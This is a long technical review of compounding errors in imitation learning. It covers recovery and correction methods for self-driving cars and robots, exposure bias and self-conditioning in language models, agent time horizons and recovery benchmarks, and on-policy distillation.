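Recording normal driving and generating off-center views afterwards, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN, takes the least human effort. NVIDIA's 2016 system, PilotNet, added cameras on either side of the main one. Their images showed the road as if the car had drifted, and engineers adjusted the steering labels to bring it back. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) credits PilotNet's developers with recognizing covariate shift and using shifted and rotated views to teach recovery. On a typical drive near NVIDIA's New Jersey office, PilotNet steered the car about 98% of the time.

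ChauffeurNet, published by Waymo researchers in 2018, altered the car's recorded path instead of the image. Its input was a top-down drawing of the scene, so engineers could shift the car off course in a recorded drive and train the learner to follow a smooth path back. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Plain cloning could not handle complex situations even with 30 million examples. The full system handled them in simulation and also drove a real car.

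With both systems, engineers still had to guess which errors the learner would make. Running the learner in a simulator avoids this guesswork. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) does this with a simulated expert that has access to the lane layout and the actions of every nearby vehicle. It also measures the covariate shift directly. When the driving model SimLingo was in control, it came much closer to collisions, measured in seconds to impact, than it had in its training data.

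Some driving methods don't use an expert during the learner's own runs. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) lets a path-prediction model drift off course, then trains it to return to the originally recorded path. *Lao Siji* (2026) retrains openpilot, a driver-assistance program, on its own simulated runs. Some examples from those runs include a teacher's path to follow, while others only penalize plans that cross the road edge or conflict with other road users. Because a penalty doesn't specify where the car should go, *Lao Siji* adds the penalty-only examples after the policy has learned to follow the route.

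*DriveMLP* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in a simulator. When researchers added random noise to the vehicle's actions, DriveMLP's performance fell much less than that of Diffusion Planner, a system trained on augmented recordings. The two systems also differ in design and in how much driving they were trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from practice at recovering.

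### Noise during the demonstration

In *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), software adds random noise to each of the expert's commands during demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot off course and the expert steers it back, so the data include recoveries before the learner has controlled anything.

The training label is the command the expert intended, without the noise. This is the important difference from the previous section, where the noisy experts' slips ended up in the labels.

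The noise should be about as large as the learner's own errors. With too little noise, the demonstrations don't cover the states the learner reaches, and too much wastes demonstrations on states the learner will never reach. DART therefore trains a policy, measures its error, adjusts the noise and collects more demonstrations. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) shows that the covariate shift is at most T√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the learner's runs and the noisy expert's, so the noise should make the two sets of runs as similar as possible.

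When people trained a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than behavior cloning. Laskey and colleagues also compared DART with DAgger on a simulated humanoid. During data collection, the noise DART added to the expert's actions reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert, which could mean many falls on a physical robot.

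The main weakness of using random noise is that it doesn't have the same pattern as a learner's mistakes. A network might take every left turn too sharply, but independent noise mostly cancels out over a few steps, so it rarely pushes the robot as far in one direction.

### Taking over the controls

In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the learner acts while a person watches. When something goes wrong, the person takes control, steers back to safety and hands control back. Only the person's actions become new training labels. The person feels the effect of each action, as in normal driving, and can stop the learner before it does damage. Kelly and colleagues report that HG-DAgger performed better than both DAgger and behavior cloning in simulated and real driving.

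This is more demanding for people than the earlier methods, because someone has to watch every run and react quickly. It also provides no labels for mistakes too small to prompt a takeover. It is still used, though. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding robot whose operator steps in when the state looks unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal. The final policy trains on the data from every round.

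### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking, in which the policy carries out several actions between observations, changes the policy instead of the data. For example, the robot in *RaC*, a 2025 study described below, receives 60 commands a second. Its policy predicts one second of movement, carries out the first half and then makes a new prediction. A one-minute task involves 3,600 commands but only 120 predictions.

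Fewer decisions do not guarantee less compounding. Suppose a chunk of K actions contains a mistake with probability ε_K. There are T/K chunks, so the chance of any mistake is at most Tε_K/K. Each mistake can still cost up to T, which gives a limit of

T²ε_K/K.

If a chunk of K actions is K times as likely to go wrong as a single action, then ε_K = Kε and the limit is still T²ε. Chunking lowers the limit only when the risk per chunk grows more slowly than the chunk's length.

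One reason action chunking might help is that a policy can't amplify its own small deviations within a chunk, as Simchowitz and colleagues argued. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that if the system is stable without feedback, chunking limits the growth of errors with no change to the demonstrations. If the system lacks this stability, the demonstrations have to change too, and the paper recommends noise injection.

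The disadvantage of executing actions in chunks is slower reactions. If a shirt slips from the gripper just after a chunk begins, the *RaC* robot continues the old movement for up to half a second. That may not matter when folding clothes, but a car traveling at 20 meters per second covers 10 meters in that time. Executing only part of each predicted sequence is a compromise between smooth movement and quick reactions.

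### RaC: back up, then try again

*RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) distinguishes two things people do after they take over from a robot. A *correction* finishes the current step of the task from wherever the robot got stuck. A *recovery* takes the robot back to a familiar earlier state, even if this undoes some progress. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, 16.6% of episodes contained a correction and 3.7% contained a recovery.

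RaC requires every operator takeover to include a recovery followed by a correction, and the episode must end as soon as the correction is finished. For example, if the robot misses a shirt collar with a hanger, the operator pulls the hanger back and then inserts it. The episode stops there because later steps would start from a state the human helped reach, which may differ from the states the policy reaches alone. To guide the operator, an overlay on the camera image shows where the grippers spent most of their time in the original demonstrations.

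Hu and colleagues argue that backing up is easier to learn than finishing the step, because the hanger can be almost anywhere above the shirt before an attempt, but only a few positions count as success. A robot that can back up reliably can try again repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5, all four of four attempts fail about 6% of the time. The gain is probably smaller than this formula suggests, because a robot that misjudges the collar may well misjudge it the same way again.

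The study used a two-armed robot for three tasks, which were hanging a shirt, sealing a container with a snap-on lid, and packing a burger into a takeout box. A fourth task, assembling blocks, was in simulation. With five hours of data, the robot completed the whole shirt task in 78.3% of 60 trials. Hu and colleagues compare this with two earlier systems:

| System | Data for hanging shirts | Full success |
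|---|---|---|
| ALOHA Unleashed | 5,345 demonstrations, about 89 hours | 75% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours, plus image and text data | About 64% |
| RaC | 5 hours of demonstrations, recoveries and corrections | 78.3% |

This comparison only loosely supports the claim of a tenfold saving in data. The systems came from different laboratories and used different robots and networks. Hu and colleagues estimated the 89 hours by assuming one minute per demonstration, and estimated GR-3's success rate by measuring a diagram. With 60 trials, the 95% confidence interval for RaC's success rate runs from about 66% to 87%, so its lead over ALOHA Unleashed could be due to chance, though the large difference in data is harder to dismiss.

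The comparisons within the study are better evidence. Hu and colleagues gave each method the same budget of human-collected data. On the shirt task, RaC needed at most half as much of this data as training on full demonstrations did to reach the same performance, and it consistently outperformed HG-DAgger. But whenever the robot completed a task unaided, the researchers added that run to the training set without counting it toward the budget. A policy trained only on demonstrations gets no such runs, so some of RaC's advantage over it may come from additional data.

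Hu and colleagues tested the two rules separately only in simulation. Operators there recorded three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, but one to two when they had to back up first. Ending the episode after each takeover also improved results, even without that requirement. RaC's lead over HG-DAgger on the real robot is therefore not due to recovery data alone.

They also report that success rose with the number of recoveries in successful runs, and they compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. However, the policies that recovered more often came from later training rounds and had more data of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show that extra recoveries caused the higher success rate.

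### π∗0.6: corrections with reinforcement learning

Human takeovers can fix large mistakes but are a poor way to teach speed or smoothness. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) add in *π∗0.6* that a takeover disrupts the task and that even experts do not intervene consistently. Their company, Physical Intelligence, therefore combined corrections with reinforcement learning. π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

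The training method, called RECAP, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator takes over in some of them.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
3. The software compares predictions about a second apart to judge whether the robot's actions brought success closer than expected.
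4. The policy trains on all the data, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" attached to each action. Human corrections always count as positive.
5. In use, the robot receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that led to progress.

The labels let the policy train on failed attempts without copying them. RaC has no such labels, so it discards the robot's part of any run that needed a takeover.

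Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The baseline was the same model after training on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Data from the robot's own attempts | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up about 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 autonomous attempts and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
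| Making a double espresso | 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. Throughput on the box task fell after the first round, then rose in the second.

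These are large gains on long, realistic tasks, but the study doesn't show how much the corrections contributed. The final model also had more data than the baseline, along with success labels, and it received corrections on only three tasks. Amin and colleagues did not train a version without the corrections or give the baseline an equal amount of new demonstrations. The T-shirt result shows that a policy can improve from its own attempts without corrections, but the task was easy. Success was already near its maximum, and most of the gain was in speed.

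Another experiment targeted a single mistake, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, the experiment used no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test. It is therefore unclear whether reinforcement learning alone removed the mistake.

Amin and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method by giving the same T-shirt data to two other reinforcement learning methods. RECAP's throughput was far higher than that of either.

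### Recovering with less human help

In much of the work from 2026, researchers try to get more from each correction or have software supply the corrections. *Recova* (2026) trains one policy for the task and another for recovery. When the robot meets a new kind of failure, a person demonstrates the repair, and the recovery policy can then handle similar failures alone. Its repairs become training data if an automatic check confirms that they restored the scene. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) has AI coding agents write small control programs that start from the states where a robot failed. The agents test each program, and the programs that work generate corrective demonstrations.

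*RoboRecover* (2026) tested whether another robot policy could supply the correction. Its researchers placed several policies in the same difficult states and found that one policy could recover from some states where another failed. In the terms of the DAgger analysis, these mistakes were reversible, but the learner lacked the skill to reverse them. The researchers then collected successful recoveries from states where the π0.5 model, a predecessor of π∗0.6, recovered less than 40% of the time and another policy more than 60%. They used these recoveries to train a separate controller that takes over for 30 steps and then hands control back.

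### Recovery data or simply more data?

A robot trained on demonstrations plus corrections usually has more data than one trained on demonstrations alone, and the amount of data can greatly affect performance. In *RePO-VLA* (2026), success at folding a towel rose from 30% to 60% when the data doubled, and to 70% when it doubled again. A fair test of corrections needs to hold the total amount of data fixed and vary only the share that shows recovery.

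A robot trained on an episode that contains a mistake and its repair could learn the mistake as well as the repair. *RePO-VLA* therefore compares two versions of DAgger-style training, one that keeps the whole episode and one that keeps only the expert's repair. A study that found no benefit from recovery data might have left too many of the mistakes in its training data.

*BEE* (2026) compared its method with two other reinforcement learning methods, giving all three the same amount of new robot data. BEE learns where human corrections agree and where they vary, and keeps the policy close to the human only where they agree. It averaged 91.2% success over four tasks, while the other two averaged 57.5% and 42.1%. Because the methods had equal amounts of new data but learn in different ways, neither the amount of data nor recovery data alone can explain the gap.

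*EgoRecovery* (2026), which combines robot data with human demonstrations, comes closest to a direct test. It fixed the robot data at 50 successful episodes and 50 recoveries, then added 200 to 800 human episodes. Adding human recoveries improved the robot's ability to recover more than adding the same number of ordinary human demonstrations did, so the difference came from the content of the data.

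Even in that study, human recoveries could not fully replace the robot's own. With only 20 robot recoveries, raising the number of human recoveries from 100 to 600 improved the score from 52.5 to 75.0, which was still below the score with 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones.

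## Do language models compound their own errors?

Rohatgi and colleagues, among others, call compounding error in language models *exposure bias*. Training on fixed text exposes a model only to correct prefixes (the text before each token), never to its own mistakes.

### Scheduled sampling and its critics

Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google proposed an early remedy, scheduled sampling, in 2015. At each position in a training text, the model receives either the correct previous token or one it generated itself, chosen at random. The proportion of model-generated tokens grows during training, much as DAgger gradually shifts control to the learner.

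Unlike DAgger, scheduled sampling has no expert to consult, so the training target is always the next word of the original text, whatever the model wrote. Suppose the text reads "she boiled two eggs" and the model writes "eggs" in place of "two". The next target is still "eggs", so the model learns to write "she boiled eggs eggs". Ferenc Huszár showed in the same year that the method can therefore favor the wrong model. If every input came from the model itself, the model would do best by ignoring the earlier words and learning only how often each word occurs at each position.

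Also in 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning instead, so that the model would learn to correct its earlier mistakes (recounted in Sinha, Arun and colleagues, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025).

Researchers disagreed about how much exposure bias mattered. In 2019, Tianxing He and colleagues gave language models corrupted prefixes and found that the text they generated afterwards largely recovered. In 2022, Kushal Arora and colleagues analyzed text generation as imitation learning and reported that errors accumulated and made the text worse. Both teams used models much smaller than today's. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, still give exposure bias as the reason for training a model on text it wrote itself.

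### LeCun's argument

In slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely correct is then

(1 − e)^n,

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With e = 0.01, it is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

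Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. A model that gets each step right with probability p can complete a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. This improvement in accuracy would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. The formula therefore implies that long answers are possible but require very low error rates.

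The formula also assumes that the error rate is constant and independent of earlier errors, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Relaxing either assumption can change the result a great deal. For 100 steps with an average error rate of 1%, the formula gives 37% of answers correct. If half of the tasks have an error rate of 2% and the other half have none, 57% of answers are correct, because the errors are concentrated in fewer answers. If the error rate is the same everywhere but the model repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do harm, 90% are correct.

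### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that the error rate is constant with a deliberately easy task. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any errors come from failing to carry out simple steps reliably.

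The tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline doesn't come from counting old mistakes again. Accuracy might fall because the growing conversation is harder to process, or because the model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

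To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length alone lowered it somewhat. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell.

Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy over long tasks but not the loss caused by earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation. A passage full of mistakes usually continues with more of them, and larger models are better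 at continuing patterns.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or the models may pay less attention to earlier turns, since their reasoning did not refer to previous answers. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because many real tasks require an agent to use what it did earlier. Asking models to check their past answers gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

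Self-conditioning makes another mistake more likely after the first, so it matters in tasks that can still succeed after a mistake. It does not lower the chance of a flawless answer, because LeCun's formula already counts an answer as wrong after one mistake.

The running total is an artificial task, and the evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read another team's annotations of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

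### Follow-up tests in 2026

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. It never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps, but its error rate in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The increase came from false alarms on new codes and from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run. Recognition did not get worse for codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier. This is not a clear case of self-conditioning, because an error rate can also rise when later steps are harder.

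Serval then tested recovery by adding 10 to the counter in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Without the reminders, Sinha and colleagues' measure would score every turn after the altered one as correct, because the model still added one each time. A single error can therefore persist without lowering the model's step-by-step accuracy, as with Kääriäinen's sequence predictor.

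Other experiments used mistakes closer to those in ordinary use:

- In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of their incorrect answers repeated one of those errors. With three wrong options per question, a single suggested error would match only about a third of wrong answers by chance.
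- *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small coding models. Seeing their own failed program lowered their success by 6.1 percentage points, while a similar amount of correct code from other tasks had no effect. For models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, starting afresh worked better than repairing the failed program. At 7 billion, the difference disappeared.
- *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small agents often repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Including the failed call in the error message made repetition about twice as likely, and repeated failures strengthened the effect further.

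These results support self-conditioning in models that answer directly, but they conflict on how model size affects it. A failed program can also contain clues for repairing it, which larger models may be better at using, whereas old mistakes in a running total don't help. The evidence that reasoning removes the effect still comes mainly from the original experiment.

### Why deleting the mistakes can backfire

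If errors in the context cause more errors, removing them may help. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy on the running-total task by showing the model only its most recent turns. But an agent's mistakes also change files, databases and bookings, and deleting the record of a mistake does not undo those changes.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how editing an agent's history affects later entries. They took 319 unfinished planning tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history but left the wrong value in place, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When a note pointed out the error and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an equally long note with no useful content. When the edited history falsely showed the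 agent entering the correct value, they got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history.

The edits differed in position and apparent author as well as in whether they were true, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a false record. A second experiment, on simulated phone and web applications, addressed this by keeping the record the same and changing the database. When a database update had not taken effect, a message reporting success lowered task completion to 28%, from 45% with a message reporting failure. When the update had taken effect, the success message raised completion to 49%, from 38% with the failure message. An agent needs an accurate record of its mistakes to repair them, though that record may also prompt new ones.

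### Time horizons and the half-life model

Data on whole tasks might also show whether agents become less reliable as they work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve that relates this time to an agent's success rate. The agent's 50% *time horizon* is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half of the time. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

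Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant chance of failure per human-minute could explain METR's results. An agent's success would then decay like a radioactive substance. If its half-life is h, its success rate on tasks of length t is

2^(−t/h).

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

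On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. These figures suggest that the agent's failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer. Success drops from 100% to 80% over the first 27 minutes, or about 0.8% per minute, and then to 50% over the next 262 minutes, or about 0.2% per minute. If the failure rate rose with task length, the ratio would be above 0.32, the value for a constant rate.

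Newer data show similar ratios. Zhao (2026) refitted METR's public results in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In version 1.1 of the task suite, nine of the ten strongest models had an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of their 50% horizon. In the original version, the ratio exceeded a quarter for two of the five strongest models, at about 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5. Zhao reports that Ord also changed his view, concluding in February 2026 that failure rates probably fall as a task goes on.

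That conclusion does not follow either, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that at every length, the agent has a half-life of 21 minutes on 30% of tasks and about 10 hours on the other 70%. It would complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, as measured, even though its failure rate never changes within any task. The overall failure rate appears to fall because the agent fails most of the difficult tasks early, so its successes at longer lengths come almost entirely from the easier ones. Zhao proves that METR's curves cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

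METR's data suggest that tasks differ a great deal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), whose figures Zhao cites, reports that repeated runs of an agent on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent.

Zhao uses these repeated runs to look for changes in the failure rate within tasks. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a comparable two-hour task succeeds. If the rate rises during a task, the two-hour run is less likely to succeed than the two one-hour runs. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For each of the five strongest models in the original release, the data favored a rate that rises over at least part of the task. In version 1.1, the same was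 true of three of the five models with suitable data. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

Even a clear result would show a rising rate within tasks only if the first hour of a two-hour task is like a complete one-hour task. Longer tasks may instead be harder from the start. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths, and METR's data do not include such tests.

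### Starting agents from damaged states

Recovery benchmarks test LeCun's other assumption directly by placing an agent where something has already gone wrong. Many insert the error artificially. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) combines inserted errors with real ones, and two other benchmarks from 2026 use only mistakes that agents made.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 such mistakes from customer service, tool use and personal app tasks. One example is switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, which returns a success message. Twelve models continued from the same points, usually after another model's mistake. To recover fully, a model had to correct the error, finish the task and leave other data intact. In tasks with a simulated user, it also had to tell the user about the mistake.

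| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: full recovery | All models: error corrected | All models: full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A notice that an error occurred | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| The location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Guidance on repairing it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Most models barely benefited from knowing where the mistake was. The recovery rates understate what the agents could do, because 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and another 57 had no known fix. On the customer service and tool use errors with a proven fix, the best model fully recovered in 54% of cases when it had repair guidance. Runs can also pass the usual test without fixing the original error, as 40 of the 84 passing runs did in the personal app tasks.

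*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) tested six agents that operate desktop computers. Each agent resumed one of its own failed runs, between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive mistake, with no warning that anything was wrong. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, 25.5%, even though an agent needed only one success in three attempts. No agent noticed more than 44% of its errors at any starting point. Agents completed only 15.6% of the runs in which they recognized the problem, compared with 12.2% of those in which they did not. Half of the errors took at least 17 steps to become visible.

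GPT-5.5 solved 85% of the simpler tasks from which these workflows were built when it started from a clean state. The difference exaggerates the harm from the errors, because the workflows are longer and the test includes only workflows that the agent had already failed. *SecondChance* also shows how hard it is to separate recovery from general ability. In a test on 18 tool use errors, many agents still could not finish the task after the error was corrected. Giving models the exact corrective commands instead of repair guidance raised the correction rate by 14.4 percentage points, but it raised the rate of full recovery by only 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

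How often recovery is possible also varies widely. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed agents' runs up to a certain point, then applied a reference solution. This still worked in 87.4% of telecom cases but only 7.6% of coding-agent cases. These figures are minimum estimates, because another repair might have worked where the reference solution failed. In DAgger's terms, recoverability differs from task to task, so no single correction for recovery could fix LeCun's formula.

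Agents can learn some of the missing skill. *CUA-Recovery* trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 successful recoveries from agents' mistakes, which raised the share of its own errors it noticed from 19.9% to 35.2%. The same amount of training on ordinary successful runs raised the share to only 23.6%, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. Complete recovery remained rare. The model's success rate rose from 1.2% to 4.7% when it started immediately after its own mistakes, but it still solved no tasks when it started 20 or more steps later.

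## How does on-policy distillation apply the idea to language models?

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behavior of another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it wrote, including its mistakes, and the teacher scores each token. Of the methods widely used for language models, this is the closest to DAgger. Whether it works better than fine-tuning on the teacher's text depends on conditions discussed earlier, such as whether the student can represent the teacher's behavior.

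### The procedure

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, sets out a simple version:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the software records the probability the student gave each token.
2. The teacher processes the same text and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point.
3. The software subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. The result is the token's score.
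4. A training step makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The updated student then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

The teacher only has to score the student's text, not write its own. A language model writes one token at a time but can score a finished text in a single pass, so using even a large teacher this way takes fairly little compute. The teacher can also score an unfinished answer. This version requires the teacher's probabilities, so it does not work with a service that returns only text.

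### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The training step reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between student and teacher. For a single token position, the divergence has two directions:

forward KL = the sum over all tokens v of teacher(v) × log[teacher(v)/student(v)]

reverse KL = the sum over all tokens v of student(v) × log[student(v)/teacher(v)]

Here teacher(v) and student(v) are the probabilities that the two models give token v. Both divergences are zero when these probabilities match for every token. Forward KL mainly penalizes the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL mainly penalizes it for giving too much to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

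The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when the student can't match the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves half of its geometry problems with coordinates and half with a diagram, and the student is too small to learn both methods properly. Forward KL pushes the student to give some probability to every step of either method, which can produce muddled answers that the teacher would never write. Reverse KL lets the student learn one method and drop the other. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reverse KL for this reason, although it makes the student's answers less varied.

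As an example, take a position with two possible tokens:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | log(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | log(0.9/0.4) ≈ +0.81 |

If the student writes A, training makes A less likely, and if it writes B, training makes B more likely. The average score is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81, or about −0.75. The reverse KL is the negative of this average, about 0.75, and the forward KL is about 0.55.

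Lowering A's probability necessarily raises B's when they are the only two tokens, but with a full vocabulary, a negative score for A does not identify which token the student should have written instead. Song and Zheng explain that the update raises the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) of the other tokens in proportion to the student's current probabilities. If the student gives B a probability of 0.399 and C a probability of 0.001, penalizing A raises B's logit 399 times as much as C's, even if the teacher gives C a higher probability than B.

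Engineers can avoid this by comparing the two models' probabilities for every token, or for the most likely few, but that takes more computation. The extra information may help little when the models already favor similar tokens. In one such case, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that scoring only the token the student wrote worked about as well as comparing probabilities for the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*).

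### A comparison with DAgger

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, present the method as imitation learning with an interactive expert and cite DAgger as their model. The two differ in several ways:

| | DAgger | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose states | The learner's, with some actions by the expert in early rounds | The student's |
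| Kind of label | The action the expert would take | The probability the teacher gives the student's token, or its probabilities for many tokens |
| Loss | A supervised loss for disagreeing with the expert's action | Usually reverse KL |
| Old data | Kept, and every new policy trains on all of it | Usually replaced by new text from the updated student |

DAgger's proof relies on training on all rounds together, so it does not cover a method that discards its old data. But discarding data makes more sense when a teacher model can easily score a new batch of text than when a person has to supply steering corrections. Generating that text still takes time, and *An RL View of OPD* (2026) proposes a training objective that can reuse older text.

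DAgger also assumes an expert who can give the right action in any state, whereas a language-model teacher can only provide probabilities for the next token. Several of on-policy distillation's failures come from this difference.

### A score for each token instead of one reward

Suppose a student writes a 2,000-token solution and makes an arithmetic mistake at token 300. Outcome-reward reinforcement learning gives the whole attempt one reward of 0, which doesn't show where it went wrong. On-policy distillation scores each of the 2,000 tokens, and the lowest scores should fall near the mistake.

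Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as simple arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger model that answers correctly, gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. Each score measures agreement with the teacher at that point in the text, so the scores can show where an error begins, but everything that follows from the error may still score well.

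To measure the benefit of detailed feedback, the company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as a teacher for the original. Distillation reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and the company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation.

This comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. It shows that copying a known strategy takes far less compute than discovering it, but not that distillation could have replaced the earlier run, since distillation copied a strategy which that run had already found.

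### The first experiments

In 2020, Alexander Lin and colleagues connected distillation with imitation learning in ImitKD, a method that mixed the student's text with a fixed dataset. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues introduced Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which lets an engineer separately choose the divergence and the share of student-written text. Their teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and their students had 77 to 800 million.

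Compared with standard distillation, training students only on their own text produced 2.1 times the improvement on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. On summarization, GKD with 5% of the articles and no human-written summaries beat both ImitKD and standard distillation with the full dataset. GKD therefore needs fewer articles, but not necessarily less computation, because the student has to keep generating new summaries.

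No single divergence was best on every task. Reverse KL clearly beat forward KL for following general instructions, but forward KL did well on arithmetic. On arithmetic, training only on student-written text beat mixing in fixed examples. The source of the text therefore mattered more consistently than the direction of the divergence.

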